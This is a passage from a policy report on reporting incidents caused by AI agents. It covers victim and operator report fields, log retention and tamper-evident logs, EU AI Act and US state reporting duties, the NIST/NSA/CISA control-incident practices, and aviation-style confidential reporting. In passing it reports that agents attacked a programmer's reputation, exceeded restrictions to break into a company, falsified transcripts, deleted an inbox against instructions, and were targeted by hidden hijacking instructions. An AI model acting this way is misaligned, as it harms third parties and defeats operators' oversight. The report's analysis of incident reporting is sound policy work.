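| Account | crabby-rathbun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Operator's contact details | None | No | Part | Yes | Part |
| Scaffold and version | OpenClaw, version unknown | Part | No | Yes | Part |
| Model and version | Several, according to the operator, who named none | No | No | Yes | Part |
| Standing instructions at the time | A personality file that the operator released about six days later | No | No | Yes | Part |
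| Operator's messages before the attack | The operator's summary | No | No | Yes | Part |
| Reasoning text and tool use | Only the resulting activity on GitHub | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| Memory read and written | None | No | No | Yes | Part |
| Intended and actual autonomy | Little supervision and no review, according to the operator | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| Contact with other agents | Some time on Moltbook, according to the operator | No | No | Yes | Part |

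Shambaugh could fully fill in three of the twelve fields and partly fill in another three. He was an expert, and most victims would be able to fill in fewer. GitHub could add the account's registration details and a fuller record of the agent's actions on its site, but nothing about why the agent wrote the attack.

The operator could answer every question except the one about harm, but also had the most reason to leave things out. A report should therefore identify who supplied each answer and whether anyone else confirmed it. The model provider could help check the operator's answers, though it has only part of the record. If the provider whose model wrote the attack had kept the text the model received, that text might contain an order from the operator or support the operator's denial.

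Small records could also help reconstruct the history of the personality file, which Shambaugh had asked for. The file's instructions required the agent to notify its user whenever it changed the file, so the operator's messages might contain dated notices. The operator was unsure when two of the lines appeared, which suggests that the agent never sent a notice about them or that the operator ignored it.

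### The smallest useful report

A report that asks victims for things only an operator knows will mostly lose the victims. It would be better to split the report in two, and ask the victim only for:

- what happened, with the time and time zone
- a saved copy of the message, post or change
- the account, address or agent identifier it came from
- the harm
- any reason to think an agent was involved, with "none" as an acceptable answer
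- a way to get in touch.

The copy matters because an agent can edit its posts afterwards, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A model provider can also search for the exact time and wording. Shambaugh could have answered all six questions on the first day. So could the man who received the hobbyist's letter, although his answer to the fifth would be "none". He could not use a form that accepted only incidents known to involve AI.

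Before a model or scaffold can be corrected, the operator must also supply the exact model version, the scaffold version, the agent's standing instructions, and the log from the original request up to the harm. If the attack came through the agent's memory, the log must go back to when the agent saved the false note. Whoever receives the victim's half of the report should ask the operator and the likely providers to preserve their logs before trying to establish who was at fault, because the logs may be lost in the meantime.

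Reports from people are worth the trouble even where companies have automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. Unlike a hobbyist's agent, those services have engineers watching them.

### Personal data and trade secrets

The log needed to explain the misdirected letter contains the letter itself and may also contain the hobbyist's contacts, none of whom agreed to appear in an incident report. Ezell and colleagues recommend redaction, but redaction can destroy the evidence. If the agent confused two men called Tom and a redactor blacks out every name, nobody can see the mistake. Replacing the names with "Tom A" and "Tom B" would preserve it, but a reader might work out who they are. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people have recovered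 personal information even from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. They conclude that an operator can't maximise both privacy and traceability.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separate versions of a report for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident, and for courts. The public version would replace the written account with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. This protects people well when incidents are common, but an unusual case is harder to hide. For example, "agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer" would identify Shambaugh at once. Broad categories also leave out details that are useful for designing tests, so testers would need access to one of the restricted versions.

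Restricted versions could also include evidence that is relevant but would be unfair to publish. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He had no obvious place to send them in confidence. Ezell and colleagues note that organisations have no secure system for sharing detailed incident data with each other.

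Companies also have secrets, including their scaffold's code and standing instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues fear that companies will under-report incidents if they expect reporting to expose those secrets. They cite European aviation as evidence that mandatory reporting can work when the rules remove people's names and protect those who report from punishment. For the most sensitive material, Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine a system on the company's premises. The public would then have to trust a small group of investigators, who may lack the necessary technical skill. Partial publication or regular summaries would help, but Ezell and colleagues leave the details to future work.

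A rival could attack an agent to force its operator to file a revealing report. The best defence is for the operator to keep much more evidence than it discloses in the report. Neither framework settles how much to disclose or in how much detail.

### Storage and retention

Storing one agent's records costs very little. Suppose MJ Rathbun had called a model once a minute for 59 hours and sent 100 kilobytes of text each time. The complete record would be about 354 megabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. Most of it would be repetition, because an agent resends its instructions and notes with every call. If each call added only 2 kilobytes of new text, a log that stored each piece once would need about 7 megabytes. For a million such agents, a provider would need 354 terabytes for the complete records, or 7 without the repetition. These numbers are invented, and agents that handle images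 or video would need far more space. Pustozerova and colleagues regard efficient storage as an unsolved research problem, particularly when the log must also resist tampering.

How long logs are kept is a bigger problem than how much space they take up. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. An accident like the misdirected letter breaks no rule, so its record would be deleted after 30 days. The median delay between first harm and disclosure in Manifold's ledger was 70 days. With that delay, a 30-day log would be gone 40 days before the public heard of the incident, unless somebody had noticed the problem earlier and saved the log.

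Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They would also keep logs longer from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. These measures are sensible, but they work only if someone recognises the risk or the failure in time. If a provider has agreed to store nothing, they accept that a full investigation may be impossible, and suggest that providers be strict about which customers qualify for such agreements.

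Pustozerova and colleagues make the same point about the EU's AI Act, under which some operators must keep logs for at least six months. An attacker can alter an agent's memory a little at a time, and the first change may be more than six months old before anyone notices. If the false bank details entered the hobbyist's notes in March and her agent first used them in October, a six-month log would include the payment but not the web page the details came from. Operators could partly fix this by keeping the record of memory changes longer than the rest of the log, since it is much smaller. Nobody yet knows how much investigators usually need to see of an agent's activity before and after an incident.

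### Altered logs and false reports

A complete log is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. Operating systems have long had better protections, such as letting programs add log entries but not change old ones.

Another protection is to make changes detectable. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The owner of the computer could still edit an entry and recompute all the codes that follow, so somebody else has to hold a recent code for comparison. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's run without changing the agent's source code and seals the record so that an auditor can check it for alterations.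 The operator can remove secrets first, under a signed statement that accompanies the record.

Such a seal proves only that nobody changed the record after it was made. MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the whole machine and could have sealed an invented log. An attacker who knows what a log records may also find a way to act without leaving an entry. Pustozerova and colleagues list the completeness and reliability of reports among the open questions. For now, the best check on an operator's log is to compare it with records that the operator doesn't control, such as GitHub's or the model provider's.

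False reports can reveal other people's secrets as well as waste investigators' time. Suppose a public database hides every category with fewer than five reports, to protect the companies involved. A firm that suspects a rival had a certain kind of incident could file four false reports of that kind. If the category then appears, someone else must have filed a real one. Adding random noise to the published totals would make this harder, but it would also obscure the rare incidents that researchers most want to see. Checking who files each report would help too, but it would discourage people who want to stay anonymous.

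Bystanders can also contaminate the evidence. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers thought this was because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue. One of them also described many attempts there to hijack visiting agents with hidden instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could use similar tricks on agents that write or analyse incident reports. An investigator who uses an AI assistant to read such pages may therefore get a refusal or a false summary, and would need to check the originals herself.

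## Who has to report an agent incident, and to whom?

The laws written for AI incidents mostly apply to companies that train the largest models or sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. They don't require the hobbyist to report her misdirected letter, and they wouldn't have required MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward. Even a developer whose agents break into another company may not have to report it.

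### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. The first, in Article 73, falls on the provider, roughly the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of the use its maker intends. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the eight areas of use that count: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk on the basis of its use, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. An agent sold to sort mail would therefore fall outside Article 73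 however much damage it did.

The provider must report a "serious incident" to the national authority that supervises the market. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 gives the provider 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A provider therefore has no duty to report harm that it never hears of or has no reason to connect with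 its system. Article 26 partly covers this gap by requiring a firm that uses a high-risk system to tell the provider and the authority about serious incidents.

In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 still applied from 2 August 2026. But Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the postponement covers Article 6, which decides what counts as high-risk. Article 6 now applies to the eight areas from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. On the most natural reading, Article 73 is in force but has almost nothing to apply to until Article 6 takes effect.

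The second duty, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, in practice the largest ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

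A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Suppose a fault in Claude affected two hiring agents, one made by Anthropic and the other by a recruitment company. Anthropic would report to the AI Office and the recruitment company would report to a national authority, so somebody would have to notice that both reports concerned the same fault.

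*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single event. The paper cites German fuel retailers whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement. It also cites the espionage campaign in which attackers divided their work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, so that no single task would clearly have been reportable.

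The criticism is fair, though the Act is broader than the draft because its definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly. The May guidelines also treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose together as one system. That helps when a single vendor sells all the agents, but not when agents run by strangers interact on a forum. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors ask the Commission to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems, which would take only a sentence or two in the final text. They call the guidelines binding, but Commission guidelines normally explain the law without adding to it, so a provider could not rely on the draft's narrow wording to excuse a failure to report.

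They also object that the draft gives users, researchers and civil society no structured way to report. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The man who received the hobbyist's letter could not easily use this route, because an agent can send a letter to the wrong person without anyone breaking the Act.

### California and New York

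California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three laws define the term identically. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to elicit such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

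SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

Arnold and Llerena tested the definition on the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had hidden doing so. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was that the incident increased catastrophic risk, since the harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena wrote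 in July, before outside investigators reported that agents had falsified small passages in some transcripts. That finding may strengthen the case for deception, but it does little to settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

More broadly, they object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until somebody has investigated it, but a report is meant to prompt that investigation. The reports also contain little more than a date and a brief summary.

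California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but these must use the same definition and explain why the incident qualifies. Scott Shambaugh could have described the attack on him in detail, but he suffered no bodily injury and had no evidence that the agent had deceived its model's developer. New York's duties have not begun, so nobody yet knows how its officials will treat reports from outsiders.

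### Three operators

The rules reach three kinds of operator very differently:

| Operator | EU AI Act | California and New York | US agencies' practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist running OpenClaw | No duty on her, because her use is private | No duty on her | Not the intended audience |
| Firm using a vendor's agent | Firm informs the vendor and the authority, and the vendor reports, but only for high-risk systems and serious incidents | No duty on the firm | May apply; voluntary |
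| Developer testing its own model | Reports serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk | Reports critical safety incidents | Main audience; voluntary |

In the hobbyist's case, only Anthropic has any duty to report, and the misdirected letter falls far below every reporting threshold. Anthropic also would not know about the letter.

Whether a firm has to report an incident depends on what it uses the agent for. If it screens job applicants with a vendor's agent, employment is one of the eight areas, and discrimination could breach laws that protect fundamental rights. From December 2027 the firm would have to report such an incident. But it might never notice a slight bias, and so never report it. A travel company whose agent made 300 mistaken hotel bookings would not have to report them under the AI Act, and neither would PocketOS have to report the loss of its live database.

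Older laws can require firms to report an agent incident. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company whose agent sent a customer's letter to the wrong person would usually have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the mistake was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice covers the data and people affected but need not identify the model or scaffold, so the authority could receive a hundred notices without learning that the same agent product caused every incident.

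A developer testing its own model has the clearest duties, but these too leave out a lot. In September OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report during the DseWiki affair. Hennis (2026) judged in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the episode fell below the Act's threshold, and suggested in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company had done more than the law required. Hennis writes for a firm that sells AI compliance training, but the reading is plausible, because hours spent deleting spam are unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

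AI-specific duties therefore don't cover most of the failures that concern the objectors. They miss accidents with ordinary office tools, attacks on someone's reputation by an agent whose operator is private, near misses outside the narrow deception category, and small harms that add up. An authority also can't hold anyone to a duty if nobody knows who ran the agent.

### The American guidance on control incidents

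On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the technical standards agency NIST published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its task. The guidance's title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the operator's organization. A control near miss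 is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition depends on control rather than harm. Summer Yue's agent fits it well, because it deleted her inbox after she had told it to confirm first. An agent that posts its results on the wrong website against instructions also fits, even if nobody minds. The misdirected letter may not fit, because the hobbyist had asked the agent to forward it and the agent's only mistake was choosing the wrong recipient.

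Deciding whether an action was uninstructed requires evidence that many third-party cases lack. The attack on Shambaugh was probably a control incident if MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, but it was not one if the operator ordered it. The agencies also exclude actions that result from a hidden instruction in a web page, because they consider the attacker to have instructed the agent.

The practices cover five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For preparation, the agencies recommend severity scores, drills and a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the organisation running the agents. Such a channel would help a wiki owner only if he knew whose agents were on his site. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices for the later stages include keeping tamper-resistant logs so that investigators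 can reconstruct what an agent did.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the last three practices are about reporting. An organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people dealing with the damage. It should meet its legal duties and then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. It should also inform the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

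The agencies wrote primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by the co-founder of a security company, objects that none of the outside parties harmed in the summer's incidents belonged to the main audience. It cites two delays. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal 84 days after the breach, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The author sells security services, but the delays are a good reason to give victims advice of their own. Any suggestion that the agencies ignored victims goes too far, since one of the ten practices is about working with them.

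NIST has acknowledged that responsibilities outside the laboratories are unclear. In November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed coordination between model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a separate section in its response guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. That section could eventually cover accidents like the hobbyist's, but as guidance it would impose no duty.

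### How pilots report their own mistakes

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries. They found that few systems are meant both for learning from incidents and for holding people responsible for them, because the two aims require opposite designs. People will not volunteer to describe their mistakes if they expect to be fined for doing so. Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each aim.

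Aviation does this with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and flies at the wrong altitude:

1. She sends NASA an account of what happened, with her name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
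2. Analysts check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA must pass such reports on, and they lose the system's protection.
3. The analysts look for urgent hazards and may phone the pilot to ask for details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her, and removes names and other identifying details from the report.
5. If the chart could mislead other pilots, NASA sends an alert without her name to whoever can correct it. It cannot order a correction.
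6. The anonymised report goes into a public database, and NASA may use it in research or its safety newsletter.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use her report to take action against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, she had no violation in the previous five years, and she reported within ten days. The returned strip is her proof of the date. The waiver gives her a reason to report quickly, even if she thinks nobody noticed.

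A system for AI agents could also separate the regulator from the body that receives reports. The incentive to report would be harder to copy, because the hobbyist has no licence to lose, as a pilot does, and faces little risk of an official penalty. MJ Rathbun's operator may have feared public anger or a lawsuit from Shambaugh more than any regulator, and a waiver like the FAA's would not protect against either. A legislature would have to decide whether an honest report should limit what a victim can claim, and many victims would reasonably object to such a limit.

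NASA keeps the pilot's identity long enough to phone her, then discards it. A hobbyist who reported anonymously from the start would be much harder to question. Analysts could give her a private code and a mailbox where they can leave questions. They would also have to get the model provider's request numbers before cutting the link to her, because they might need the provider's log to identify the fault. The provider could often use those numbers to identify her account, so it would have to promise not to act against the account for an honest mistake.

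Analysts would also find it harder to tell mistakes from deliberate acts. An operator who had ordered an attack could report it as an agent's accident, hoping for protection. In aviation, radar and radio records help show what a pilot did. The body receiving agent reports would need similar outside evidence, perhaps from the model provider, before it issued an alert about a particular model. It could warn the public sooner about a dangerous default setting, because that warning would be useful even if the operator had lied about her instructions.

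### Combining several kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Certain organisations would have to report specified incidents. Other organisations and individuals could voluntarily report incidents that those rules don't cover, following clear guidelines. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own accessible channel. A central authority would set minimum requirements for all reports, and agencies for particular industries could add to them. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents and recommend changes, as investigators do after transport accidents.

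For third-party agents, this is the most promising of the designs because no single party has all the facts. The man who received the hobbyist's letter could use only the channel for the public. The hobbyist could use the voluntary channel, and a developer could have duties under the mandatory one. If all three used compatible records, an analyst could match the man's complaint with the hobbyist's account and the developer's log.

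Experience in aviation suggests that overlapping channels help. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. The 91 per cent rate is encouraging compared with the 6 per cent of adverse drug reactions reported in the median medical study. But unlike a misdirected e-mail, a bird strike tends to leave a mark on the aircraft and involves trained staff who know what happened.

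The summary of CSET's proposal leaves the contents of the reports to later research, and the proposed investigation agency could not question operators without identifying them. The design would need technical measures such as identifiers and retained logs to reach many anonymous operators. It could work for large firms and developers with far fewer of these measures.

Some information can be shared without a formal report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notice to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A scaffold-maker could warn others about a near miss through such an exchange without first deciding whether it met a legal definition.

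### The case against wider duties

The most obvious objection is the burden of reporting. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would make it harder for small teams to find and share failures. It suggests common templates and shared testing facilities. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice when an incident happens and a fuller report once they have dealt with it. Less urgent incidents could wait for a periodic report. These proposals would work well for a laboratory or a large software company, but even a simple notice would be a burden for someone who had installed a free program to sort her mail.

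Wider duties could also produce more reports than officials can read. As a made-up example, if a million hobbyists each had to report one agent mistake a month, and an official spent ten minutes on each report, the 12 million reports a year would take 2 million hours, the work of about 1,100 full-time staff. Most such reports would concern trivial errors, and the serious ones could get lost among them. Software could group similar reports but might overlook unusual ones. A voluntary channel avoids some of the volume, but CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

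The strongest objection is that liability discourages candour. Reporting a failure gives regulators and claimants evidence against the company, and a company can avoid having anything to report by not investigating. National Law Review's article predicts that courts will use the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct and that the new definitions will appear in demands for documents. It advises companies to consider placing investigations under a lawyer's direction, which can keep the findings confidential. This is sensible advice for a client, but following it could keep the most useful part of an investigation from everyone else who runs the same agent.

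Arnold and Llerena reply that under voluntary disclosure, companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A reporting duty that applied to all companies would reduce that disadvantage. They would also allow anonymised and combined reports, and set minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company could not avoid reporting by not looking for problems. This answers much of the objection for developers, which are few and easy to identify. Confidentiality has a drawback for victims, though, since they may not be able to learn from a confidential report who harmed them.

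Extending the same duty to hobbyists would achieve much less, because an authority could rarely detect a failure to report and an operator who wanted to hide would ignore the duty. It makes more sense to give hobbyists a safe way to report and to place the duties on parties that an authority can find. A model provider or a platform such as GitHub could be required to accept a victim's complaint, preserve the relevant records for a fixed period and pass the complaint to the operator if it can. Neither would first have to decide whether the event was a serious incident, a critical safety incident or a control incident.
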